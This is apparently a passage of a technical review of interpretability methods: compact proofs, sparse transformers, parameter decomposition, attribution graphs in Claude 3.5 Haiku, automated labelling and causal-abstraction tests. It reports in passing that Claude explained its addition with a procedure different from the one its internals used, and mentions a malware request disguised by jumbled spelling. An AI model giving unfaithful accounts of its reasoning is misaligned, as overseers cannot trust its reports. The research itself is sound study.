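Gross and colleagues tested the idea on 151 one-layer transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Their explanation was that each network's single attention head attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and copies what it attends to. The networks were right 99.9 per cent of the time. Checking every input took about 2⁴⁷ operations. A proof that checked attention and copying separately took about 2²⁵, some four million times fewer, and guaranteed 95 per cent accuracy on average. A proof that relied on more of the explanation took 2²¹ operations but guaranteed only 70 per cent accuracy.

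Wu and colleagues applied the method to 100 networks trained on shuffles of five items. Because of the symmetry in their explanation, running the idealised network once was enough to check all of its answers. Their proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 for checking every input, and guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 of the networks. This is strong evidence for the unified account in those 45. The proof based on cosets alone guaranteed nothing for any of the 100, but this is weaker evidence against cosets because, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, a proof can fail simply by overestimating the errors. Their own proof guaranteed nothing for about half the networks, many of which did not fit the explanation, for instance because some pairs of vectors had no neuron.

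The main obstacle is the part of the network that looks like noise. If ten leftover terms each add or subtract 1 at random, their total is typically about 3, but a proof has to allow for 10. The problem grows with depth, because

error after a layer ≤ K × error before it + new error,

where K is the most that the layer can stretch a difference. If K is 2, an error of 0.01 could grow to about 10 after ten layers, even without new errors.

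Researchers had also been writing a separate compact proof by hand for every network and task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) shows how, in principle, to generate these proofs from a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that covers several layers at once. In a language model with 33 million parameters, the method gave meaningful guarantees for single MLP layers but not for the whole model. So compact proofs are still mainly a way to compare explanations of networks small enough to check by brute force.

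### Training networks with fewer connections

Another approach is to train networks that are easier to explain. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code. They forced most of the weights to be zero by keeping only the largest ones in each matrix after each training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections to trace.

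They wrote 20 simple coding tasks and searched each model for the smallest circuit that could do each task when everything outside the circuit was replaced with averages. The sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary, dense models that predicted code equally well. Deleting the circuits from the sparse models made them much worse at the tasks.

One task is to close a string of text. Python strings can open with a single or a double quotation mark, and must close with the same kind. The sparse model does this in two steps:

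1. In the first MLP block, one neuron responds to an opening mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key, so the last position attends to the opening mark. It uses the second neuron's signal as its value, so it copies the kind of mark and raises the score of the matching one.

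The whole circuit has 12 nodes, such as neurons and attention channels, joined by nine weights. The main components have 41 connections to the rest of the model, so most of their connections are not used in this task. Some components also respond to other things in ordinary code, so their labels may not be accurate everywhere.

A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, then checks whether the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues tested this explanation by using it to predict new mistakes, which gives better evidence than reproducing the answers that led to it. They expected long lists to dilute the average, since two brackets in ten tokens give 0.2 but two in 100 give 0.02. The model did close long nested lists with too few brackets, and dense models of similar ability also failed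 on them. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment could also make the model close a simple list with two brackets.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues doubt that sparse models will ever match the most capable models. They had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They explained three circuits by hand, choosing ones that looked simple, and each still took about a day.

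To connect the method to ordinary models, the researchers trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one. Learned translations, called bridges, convert activity between the two before every attention and MLP layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for quotation mark type and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce a single quotation mark after a double one. A similar test with colons had a weaker effect. These early results suggest that the two models represent some of the same information, but not that they process it through the same circuit.

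*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) studies individual weights instead of circuits. It reports that people can interpret a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models, far more than in dense ones. A weight can still do different things in different circuits, so it may need more than one description.

### Splitting a trained network's weights

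Parameter decomposition splits the weights of an ordinary trained network into simpler pieces. Braun and colleagues proposed the first version in 2025, and later that year Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey published one that takes less compute. Both teams worked mainly with small artificial examples. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues extended the approach to a complete four-layer language model with 67 million parameters.

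In the first version, every piece took as much memory as the whole network. The later versions write each weight matrix W as a sum of much smaller pieces:

W ≈ Σ uᵢvᵢᵀ.

Given an input x, piece i produces (vᵢ · x)uᵢ, which *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) describes as reading the direction vᵢ and writing the direction uᵢ. If x has no component along vᵢ, the piece contributes nothing. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

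A matrix can be split in endless ways, so the method requires that the pieces add up to the original weights, that each piece be simple, and that each input need as few pieces as possible. A second network learns which pieces an input needs. Removing any combination of the others must leave the output unchanged. Suppose two pieces add 5 and −5 to the same quantity. Removing both changes nothing, so they look unnecessary, but removing only one changes the quantity, which shows that both are active. The second version from 2025 tested random combinations. The 2026 version searches for the combination whose removal does the most damage and trains the pieces so that removing it doesn't change the output.

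Many of the resulting pieces were easy to interpret, and those in attention layers usually spanned several heads. One pair, for example, detects "it" followed by a verb such as "is". A circuit made of whole heads cannot show such pieces separately. The researchers also used the pieces to edit the model's weights by hand and change how it predicts emotions, although they present this only as a proof of concept. The method needed fewer active pieces than transcoders, which imitate a layer using sparse learned features, to reach the same accuracy under standard training.

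Two later papers try to make the method practical for larger models. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) saves computation by recovering only the pieces that a network uses on a chosen set of data. *Weights Read and Write Features* ties the pieces more closely to the network's activations. Decomposing a language model doesn't produce a single formula that covers every possible input, as there is for modular addition, and researchers still have to work out how the pieces interact to produce a particular answer.

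## Tracing and labelling the steps behind one answer

Researchers can also trace how a large language model reached one answer to one prompt. They record the result in an attribution graph, a diagram of which features contributed to the answer and by how much. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) set out the method that later studies have built on. The team works at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and tried the method on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024.

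### Building an attribution graph

The method begins by replacing the model's MLP blocks with something easier to read. A transcoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict an MLP block's output from the block's input, so its features account for what the block does. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of the MLP block there and in every later layer:

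a(k) = g(E(k) x(k))

ŷ(n) = Σ D(k, n) a(k), summed over layers k up to n.

Here x(k) is the residual stream at layer k, a(k) holds the strengths of that layer's features, and ŷ(n) is the predicted output of the MLP block in layer n. E and D are learned matrices, and g sets any strength below a threshold to zero. Training reduces the prediction error and penalises using many features at once. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active at each token.

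Letting features write to many layers makes the graph shorter. Models often strengthen the same signal layer after layer, and single-layer transcoders need a new feature for each step. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", they produced a seven-step path of only Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version reduced to features in layer 1. The shorter graph is easier to read but may misrepresent the model. In the longer graph, Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthened each other in turn. If the original model also does this, the cross-layer graph leaves out that interaction.

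The transcoder's predictions are imperfect, and their errors accumulate. When the researchers replaced every MLP block in the 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same on only half of their test prompts, a set that excluded easily predicted tokens. To study a particular prompt, they therefore add the missing part of each block's output back in as a fixed quantity, called an error node. They also freeze the attention weights and the divisors in layer normalisation at their values from the original run. The repaired model gives exactly the original output on that prompt. Because the error nodes guarantee this match, it is not evidence that the two models reach the answer in the same way.

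With these quantities frozen, the direct effect of one feature on another is a simple multiplication. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t has the weight

A(s→t) = a × w(s→t),

where a is the strength of the source on this prompt and w is the amount that each unit of that strength adds to the target's input. For single-layer transcoders, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, write the second factor as

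w(s→t) = dᵀJe.

The source writes in direction d, the target reads direction e, and J combines the frozen attention heads and residual connections between them. A cross-layer transcoder has one such term for each layer the source writes to.

In an invented example, a "Dallas" feature is active at strength 4 and writes in the direction (1, 0). An attention head with a weight of 0.5 copies this to the last position, where a "Texas" feature reads the direction (0.6, 0.8). Then w is 0.5 × (1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8) = 0.3, and the edge is 4 × 0.3 = 1.2. If the other edges into the "Texas" feature are 1.5 and −0.7, its total input is 2.0. If its threshold is 1, the feature is active, but without "Dallas" its input would be 0.8 and it would switch off. An edge that supplies 60 per cent of a feature's input can therefore be responsible for all of its activity.

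Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. They ignore the signs of the edges and scale the ones coming into each node so that they add up to 1. They then multiply the scaled edges along every path and add up the paths. If M is the matrix of scaled edges, the total influence of each node on every other node is

M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)⁻¹ − I.

For example, if "Dallas" supplies 0.5 of the input to "Texas" and "Texas" supplies 0.4 of the input to "Austin", that path gives "Dallas" an influence of 0.2 on "Austin". By default, the researchers keep the nodes responsible for about 80 per cent of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98 per cent of what remains. This typically leaves one in ten nodes, which may still be hundreds, and one in 500 edges.

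Researchers then have to interpret the graph by hand. They label each feature using the texts that activate it and the tokens it makes more likely, and they group features that play the same role on the prompt into "supernodes". In one example, the model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts, but only the word's first letter mattered here, so the researchers grouped them into one supernode. They tried several ways of automating the grouping, but none covered all the cases they needed.

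The labelled graph is a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers change the strength of a supernode in that model, often to the negative of its original value, and check whether later features and the answer change as expected from the graph. Some agreement is automatic because, while attention is frozen, the direct effect of one feature on the next follows from the same arithmetic that produced the edge between them. If the graph runs from A to B to C to the answer, suppressing A is almost certain to reduce B, so the researchers learn more from whether C and the answer also change.

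To check the graphs more broadly, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts. The influence of one feature on another in a graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. *DifFRACT* (2026) reports median correlations between 0.57 and 0.69 for similar graphs of three image generators. Predictions were worse over longer distances. When Ameisen and colleagues disturbed the 18-layer model and its replacement in the same way, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later but diverged over the following layers. A graph is therefore better evidence about neighbouring steps than about a long chain, unless someone has tested the whole chain.

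### Three findings in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. They labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects of interventions, so they could not adjust the labels to fit the results.

One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could get there by identifying the state first or by using a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, and the graph contained both routes. "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with features for saying a capital to promote "Austin", but "Dallas" features also had direct edges to the "Austin" features. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features and left the features for saying a capital largely unchanged, while suppressing the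 features for the word "capital" weakened the features for saying a capital and left the "Texas" features largely unchanged.

The researchers got more convincing evidence by swapping features. They found "California" features on a matching prompt about Oakland, then activated them on the Dallas prompt while suppressing "Texas", and the model answered "Sacramento". So the intermediate step can evidently determine the answer. The swap doesn't show how much the model normally relies on that step instead of the shortcut, because the researchers chose how strongly to activate "California". When they substituted places that were not US states, they sometimes had to activate the new features more strongly.

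Another prompt was for a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The model's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, so the model had candidate rhymes before it started the second line, even though it produces one token at a time. The "rabbit" features also promoted features for comparisons, which contributed to the choice of "like". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit".

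Suppressing both candidates and adding a feature for "green" changed the final word only when the researchers did it at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, they injected features for "rabbit" and "green", and the line ended with the injected word in 70 per cent of cases. This is strong evidence that such features can direct a whole line. However, they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. The transcoder may have missed these features in the other poems, or the model may not always plan. Other work, including *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), looks for planning in other models.

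For 36 + 59, the graph had parallel paths. One estimated the total at about 92. Another worked out the last digit, using a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and that promotes answers ending in 5. Together they gave 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, as if it had kept the rough total and added 9 to 9 for the last digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the final 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. These interventions are better evidence that the model handles size and last digit separately than that it follows any exact rule for the last digit.

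The 6-and-9 feature was also active on an academic citation, where the model had to predict the publication year from the journal's volume number and the year the journal began. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. The label therefore also applies to some additions that aren't written as sums. When asked how it had reached 95, the model described adding the last digits and carrying the 1, which differs from the procedure in the graph.

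### What the graphs leave out

These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even the successful explanations cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Transcoder error is one reason for failure. Reconstruction error averaged about 11.5 per cent in the 18-layer model and 21.7 per cent in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Error nodes have no inputs in the graph, so a path traced back from the output stops when it reaches one. In one representative graph of the 18-layer model, 61 per cent of the influence on the output could be traced back to the input tokens, compared with 37 per cent when using single-layer transcoders. Unusual text makes the problem worse. In a request for malware disguised with jumbled spelling and capitals, nearly all the nodes on the jumbled words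 were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace why the model refused.

The graphs also show only active features, although an answer can depend on a feature being inactive. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, and features for familiar names suppress them. To find this mechanism, the researchers had to compare prompts about a real person, Michael Jordan, with prompts about an invented one, Michael Batkin. A graph for Michael Jordan alone would not have included the suppressed features.

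Each graph covers a single prompt, and its features are often too specific for the explanation to apply to other prompts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during". Many features seemed to mean "say 'during'", but none was active on all twelve prompts. The researchers also looked at how strongly features are connected regardless of the prompt. These connections were hard to interpret because many of the strong ones join features that are never active together, and so have no effect.

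Researchers can also judge the method by applying it to a mechanism that has already been studied. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder on GPT-2 small and revisited the greater-than task. The replacement model had a token accuracy of 59 per cent. The researchers traced the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", selected influential features, and measured each one's effect on every possible end year as they varied the start year.

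The graph led them to relevant features, including some that distinguish odd from even numbers, but these only partly matched the earlier account. In the original study, the effects of individual neurons varied clearly with the start year. The strongest feature behind the answer "18" mostly promoted end years above 60, with no clear dependence on the start year, so it could promote 62 even after 1790. The texts that activated this feature suggested that it detected larger years. Another feature worked only for start years from 1706 to 1714 and promoted end years from about 1710 to 1730.

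Part of the difference probably comes from using only one prompt to choose features. A graph for 1711 need not include a feature that matters only for 1760. Goodfire's results support circuit tracing as a way of finding relevant parts, but a reader could not have worked out from that one graph how the model handles the whole task.

### Explaining where attention goes

Because the method freezes attention, it can't explain why a head attended to one token and not another. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph showed information moving from the first "Sally" to the answer, but not how the heads came to attend to that token, which is the interesting part of induction.

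Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in much of this gap. An attention score depends on the residual stream at the position that attends (the query side) and the position it might attend to (the key side). If the activity at each position is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

score = Σ aᵢbⱼ(uᵢᵀWvⱼ) + terms for biases and errors.

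Feature i has strength aᵢ and direction uᵢ on the query side, feature j has strength bⱼ and direction vⱼ on the key side, and W combines the head's query and key matrices. The largest terms show which pairs of features raised or lowered the score most.

The researchers also had to find out which attention heads carried the information along each edge. An edge between transcoder features can cross many layers, and the number of possible routes through the heads grows exponentially with the number of layers crossed. They therefore trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. The drawback is that contributions through MLP blocks are no longer linear, as they were with transcoders, and so may apply only to the prompt being studied.

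On the Aunt Sally prompt, the heads attended to "Sally" partly because of a general preference for names and partly because of features for the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle features from the key side of the important heads, about 3 to 10 per cent of all heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. When they also froze the attention of the other heads, they got the same effect by changing fewer than half as many heads, which suggests that later heads normally compensate for the change.

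Researchers also used the method to test some guesses from the earlier graphs. In a French prompt asking for the opposite of "petit" (small), heads used features for opposites to turn "small" into "large". Suppressing these features made the model offer synonyms of "small". In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the heads attended to features that marked the correct option. Error nodes still hid much of how the model identified 1945 as correct.

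Kamath and colleagues studied how the model answers yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?". Some heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, leading to "Yes", while others did so when they clashed, leading to "No". The researchers found no clear evidence of the more expected method, in which the model recalls a banana's usual colour and compares it with the one in the question. When they replaced a "yellow" feature with a "red" one on the query side of these heads, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads responded to correct and incorrect sums, so they may check many kinds of statement, but the researchers had not established how widely this holds.

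The pairs of features explain a head's score for each position, but the attention weights depend on how the scores at different positions compare. A head may attend to "Sally" because its score there is high or because something lowered the scores elsewhere. The method also calculates the negative contributions, but a person still has to find the ones that mattered.

### Having language models write the labels

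*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* reports that computing a graph takes from seconds for a Qwen-3 model with 0.6 billion parameters to a minute or two for one with 14 billion. According to Lindsey and colleagues, a trained person usually needs one to two hours to understand the overall picture, and follow-up tests can take longer. Yang and colleagues, who extended the method to a model that takes images as well as text, still used human experts for labelling because they considered human labels the most accurate.

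Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, automated the whole process. They used the MLP neurons that relevance patching picks out, though their method can also work with learned features. A person usually labels a neuron from the text just before it activates and the tokens it directly promotes. In Llama 3.1 8B, however, the preceding eight tokens were enough to account for most neurons' activity only in the first three layers. ADAG therefore gives each neuron a profile made of two lists, one for what drives it and one for what it promotes:

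contribution of input token i = xᵢ · ∂m/∂xᵢ

contribution to output token j = m · ∂Lⱼ/∂m.

Here m is the neuron's activation, xᵢ is the vector for input token i, and Lⱼ is the logit of output token j. The derivatives come from the simplified backward pass of relevance patching, so these are estimates of the neuron's effects on the prompt. ADAG then produces the labels in four steps:

1. It compares each pair of neurons, giving one similarity for their inputs (P) and another for their outputs (Q). It treats negative similarities as zero and combines the two as 2PQ/(P + Q).
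2. It averages these scores over the prompts on which both neurons appear and uses them to sort the neurons into groups. The researcher chooses the number of groups.
3. A language model writes several descriptions of what activates each group, and another writes descriptions of which outputs the group promotes.
4. A language model receives a description without the original numbers and tries to predict them. The correlation between its predictions and the true values is the description's score, and ADAG keeps the description with the highest score.

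The formula in step 1 gives a high score only to neurons that are alike in both respects. With similarities of 0.9 and 0.1, it gives 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.5. Two neurons that respond to "Dallas" but push the answer in opposite directions score zero. If both were in the same group, their effects could cancel when researchers intervene on it. When Arora and colleagues sorted neurons into 64 groups this way, almost no pairs within a group had entirely opposite effects. With standard clustering methods, the share of such pairs was 10 to 23 per cent.

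The researchers compared the labels with human ones on eight groups that people had already made for the Dallas question. An expert wrote descriptions from the same information the language models received. Descriptions of what activates a group scored about the same, averaging 0.779 for the expert and 0.774 for the language model. For descriptions of what a group promotes, the language model scored 0.812 and the expert 0.648.

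The comparison probably overstates how well the language models did. ADAG wrote 20 descriptions for each list, scored them on the same prompts it had used to write them, and kept the one with the best score. Only one person supplied the human labels. The results suggest that language models can summarise these profiles well enough for another language model to use, but they don't show that a person would understand the circuit better.

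The researchers checked the labels separately by ablating groups while the model answered the Dallas question. The model initially gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5 per cent. Ablating a group that ADAG had found and labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered this to 52.7 per cent and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1 per cent. Ablating a group for the first token of a capital city made "Texas" the top answer. Both results fit the labels. Ablating most other groups on their own had little effect, so the test gives little evidence about whether their labels are right.

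A simpler method also worked on this kind of question. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026), the language model GPT-5 mini first describes each transcoder feature, using five texts that activate the feature and the tokens the feature promotes or suppresses. It then groups the 50 most influential features by their descriptions, assigns the others in batches, and makes a final pass to merge or remove groups. The method doesn't use the edges between features or their positions in the model being explained. It costs about 3 to 6 cents for a graph of 80 nodes and 61 cents for one of 585.

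The researchers tested the method on Gemma-2-2B with 100 questions about the capital of the state or country containing a given place. In 97 graphs, it found a supernode for the intermediate state or country. In two others, it missed relevant features that were present, and in the last, the pruned graph contained no such features. Suppressing the supernodes made the correct answer less likely, and doubling their strength made it more likely, even on questions that the model got wrong. The labels therefore identified steps that affected the answers, though on a task where the unstated step has a familiar name.

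The method put 60 per cent of the transcoder features into groups, but only 22 per cent of the neurons. For a question about Burlington, only the transcoder graph had a group for Vermont. Using neurons avoids having to train transcoders, but Patel and colleagues suspect that many neurons do not represent a clear concept.

### What a readable label shows

Patel and colleagues also compared their supernodes with human-made ones on 15 graphs. In one test, a language model received the description of a supernode and ten feature descriptions, and had to pick the one feature that belonged to the supernode. In another, it had to pick which five of ten passages activated the supernode's features. For this comparison, the automatic method used only the 100 most influential features in each graph, because using all of them would have produced much larger groups than the human-made ones.

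| Supernodes | Finds the right feature | Finds the right passages |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Automatic | 83.1% | 82.1% |
| Random | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% |

The automatic groups did much better only on the test that compares descriptions with descriptions. GPT-5 mini had formed those groups by reading the feature descriptions, so their members unsurprisingly had similar descriptions. A person might group two features because both feed the same later step, and this test could penalise that choice even if it explained the answer better. The human and automatic groups were almost equal on the passage test, which depends less on the wording of feature descriptions.

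On addition problems, Patel and colleagues' method scored well, but its labels rarely described how the model adds. They ran it on about 200 problems and used a language model to classify the 1,885 resulting labels. Only 12 named any arithmetic mechanism. About 65 per cent described tokens such as particular digits or the plus sign, and another 29 per cent described producing a number. None of the labels in their two example graphs mentioned carrying, rough totals or combining last digits. On 20 of these graphs, the supernodes still scored 87 per cent for finding the right feature and 70 per cent for finding the right passages. The researchers concluded that the scores measure whether a group is coherent, and that a coherent group doesn't necessarily reveal how the model adds.

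Better grouping might not solve this if the feature descriptions are already wrong. Ameisen and colleagues made similar mistakes when they labelled addition features by hand from examples of text. They mistook a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 for a feature for any sum ending in 5, because that is what usually followed. A feature for any sum ending in 5 would also respond to numbers ending in 7 and 8, so they distinguished the two by plotting the feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Researchers can rarely check a feature on every relevant input, and Ameisen and colleagues expect such mistakes to be worse for vaguer subjects, such as refusing a harmful request.

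A label can also be too specific. In a set of prompts about taking pills, Arora and colleagues found a group that ADAG had labelled "urgent medication reminders". Ablating the group had a large effect on the model's advice, which confirmed that the group mattered but not that its label was right. The researchers thought the group was responsible for following instructions in general.

Automatic labels may be most useful for choosing which graphs to study. Patel and colleagues labelled graphs for 1,000 Wikipedia passages and had GPT-5.4 rate how interesting each one was. They reviewed ten by hand and found two worth reporting. In one, the model completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Features for rivers were active although the text had not mentioned water, and the model's full continuation was "Fork of the Flathead River". The researchers suggest that the model was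 planning ahead, but the features might instead reflect a simpler association between "North Fork" and river names. One test would be to replace the river features with features for another kind of place before "Fork" appears, and see whether the model writes a different phrase that leads to that kind of place.

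## Testing a proposed algorithm by swapping internal values

Labels for the parts of a circuit often suggest an algorithm for the whole task. To test the algorithm, researchers write it as a high-level model, a small diagram of variables and the steps that connect them. They change a variable in the model, make the matching change to the network activity thought to hold that variable, and compare the two outputs. Under causal abstraction, the theory behind this test, a network carries out a high-level model if matched interventions on the two always give matching outputs. The test differs from causal scrubbing, which makes replacements that should leave the behaviour unchanged, in that the high-level model has to predict the new output.

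### Swapping a running total

Suppose a network adds three numbers, a + b + c, and a researcher proposes that it first computes S = a + b and then adds c. The test uses a base input, such as (1, 2, 3), where S is 3 and the answer is 6, and a source input, such as (4, 5, 6), where S is 9 and the answer is 15. In the high-level model, replacing the base value of S with the source value gives 9 + 3 = 12. To make the same swap in the network, which is called an interchange intervention, the researcher copies the activity that supposedly holds S from the source run into the base run and lets the later layers finish. An output of 12 supports the hypothesis. An output of 6 would mean that the copied activity made no difference, and 15 would suggest that it held the complete total.

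One pair of inputs is not enough to show that the network adds a and b first. The output would also be 12 if the network added b and c first and the researcher had copied that sum (1 + 11 = 12), or if it added a and c first and the researcher had copied that one (10 + 2 = 12). Each number in this source is 3 larger than its counterpart in the base, so replacing any two of them adds 6. The source (2, 5, 8) separates the three hypotheses, because the predicted output is 10 if the network adds a and b first, 14 if it adds b and c first, and 12 if it adds a and c first.

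Researchers therefore test many pairs and report the interchange-intervention accuracy:

accuracy = pairs on which the two outputs match after the swap / pairs tested.

Full equivalence requires a match on every possible pair, which researchers can rarely check. The score also needs a baseline. If a variable has only two values, about half of random pairs may share a value, and a swap that does nothing counts as a match on those pairs.

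### Learning where the network keeps a value

Copying whole neurons works only if the neurons that store S store nothing else. In an invented example, a network uses two neurons to store S along the direction (0.6, 0.8) and c along (0.8, −0.6). Its later layers read both values and add them. The activity is (4.2, 0.6) for the base (1, 2, 3) and (10.2, 3.6) for the source (4, 5, 6). Copying the first neuron from the source gives (10.2, 0.6), which the later layers read as S = 6.6 and c = 7.8, for a total of 14.4. Copying only the second neuron gives a total of 6.6. Neither matches 12, the total expected from the source's S and the base's c, even though the network does compute S.

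Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, deals with this by rotating the activity until the variable lines up with one or more coordinates. It swaps those coordinates and rotates back. For a single direction v of length 1, the result is

h′ = h(base) + [v · h(source) − v · h(base)] v.

With v = (0.6, 0.8), the bracketed term is 9 − 3 = 6, so h′ = (4.2, 0.6) + 6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (7.8, 5.4). The later layers then compute with S = 9 and c = 3 and output 12.

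The researcher doesn't need to know v in advance. Training starts from a random rotation and adjusts it until the network's outputs after swaps match the high-level model's. The network's own weights stay fixed. In the original method, the researcher chooses how many coordinates each variable gets, but a later version, boundless DAS, learns that number too.

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) reviews the method's earlier findings. In a small network trained to judge whether the items were equal in both of two pairs or unequal in both, the method found an intuitive algorithm that matched exactly, but only in directions spread over several neurons. A 2023 study by several of the same researchers applied the boundless version to Alpaca, an early instruction-following language model, as it solved a simple reasoning task.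 The proposed algorithm correctly predicted the effect of about 85 per cent of swaps, even on tests that differed considerably from the training examples.

Wu and colleagues also applied DAS to the IOI task in GPT-2 small. Their high-level model has one yes-or-no variable, whether the repeated name came first in the sentence, and uses it to choose the other name. At the final token, a single direction scored about 11 per cent in the residual stream entering layer 8, 48 per cent in the output of that layer's attention, and 69 per cent in the stream leaving the layer. This fits the original account, in which S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on the position. But head 8.6 scored 0 alone and less than 20 per cent with head 8.10, so the researchers concluded that the information is spread over all the heads in the layer. The score does not count effects that move the model only part of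 the way towards the other name.

### Swaps through inactive directions

A swap can give the right answer by a route that the network does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that copies a number x to its output through three hidden neurons:

h = (x, 0, x), output = 0 · h₁ + 2 · h₂ + 1 · h₃.

Only the third neuron carries x to the output. The first neuron also holds x, but its output weight is 0. The second has an output weight of 2, but its activity is always 0. Let x be 1 in the base and 5 in the source, and consider a swap along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, the diagonal between the first two neurons. The first neuron's activity differs by 4 between base and source, so the swap changes the base activity from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the third neuron had been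 swapped, even though its activity did not change.

To detect such cases, Makelov and colleagues divide v into a part that the next weights map to zero and a remainder, then repeat the swap with only the remainder. If most of the effect disappears, they call the original result an illusion. They report illusions in GPT-2 models on IOI and factual recall.

Wu and colleagues replied that the test also rejects the third neuron, which both sides accept as the real route. The output weights use only part of that neuron's direction, (0, 0, 1). That part is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and swapping along it raises the output only from 1 to 1.8. They argue that activity normally varies partly in directions that later weights ignore, so a direction that correctly represents a variable will usually overlap with those ignored directions.

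The general point is sound, but the example depends on leaving the shortened direction at its reduced length. Wu and colleagues do this and say that rescaling it to length 1, as the original code does, would make the drop larger. In this network, however, rescaling removes the drop, because the swap again gives 5. The swap also gives 5 for the misleading diagonal, so the test can't tell the two directions apart in either version.

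The evidence from real models was also weaker than the word "illusion" suggests. In the MLP layers on IOI, the directions reached an interchange-intervention accuracy of at most 4.2 per cent, which Wu and colleagues regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had relied on how far the logit difference fell. If a swap lowers the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about 50 per cent, although the model's answer is unchanged. In the experiment on facts, Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts, so a direction only had to return the source's answer and might not work for any other fact.

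The diagonal is still not a good account of the copying network, because the second neuron never carries anything in normal use. One can use the diagonal to control the output, but it is wrong to say that x travels through the first two neurons.

### Maps that can fit any algorithm

DAS assumes that a rotation is enough to expose a variable. Networks may encode some information in more complicated ways, and the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible function φ as the alignment map. The researcher computes z = φ(h) for both inputs, swaps part of z, and converts the result back with the inverse of φ. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that with no limit on φ, any algorithm for a task fits any network that meets five conditions:

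- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different activity at every layer.
- At every layer, some pattern of activity leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The result depends mostly on the second and third conditions. A complicated enough map can act as a lookup table, which identifies the inputs from their activity, finds the algorithm's answer, and moves the activity to a state that produces it. The map then contains the algorithm, regardless of what the network was doing. The researchers think these conditions are reasonable in practice, and they proved that, ignoring rounding, untrained transformers almost certainly meet the second.

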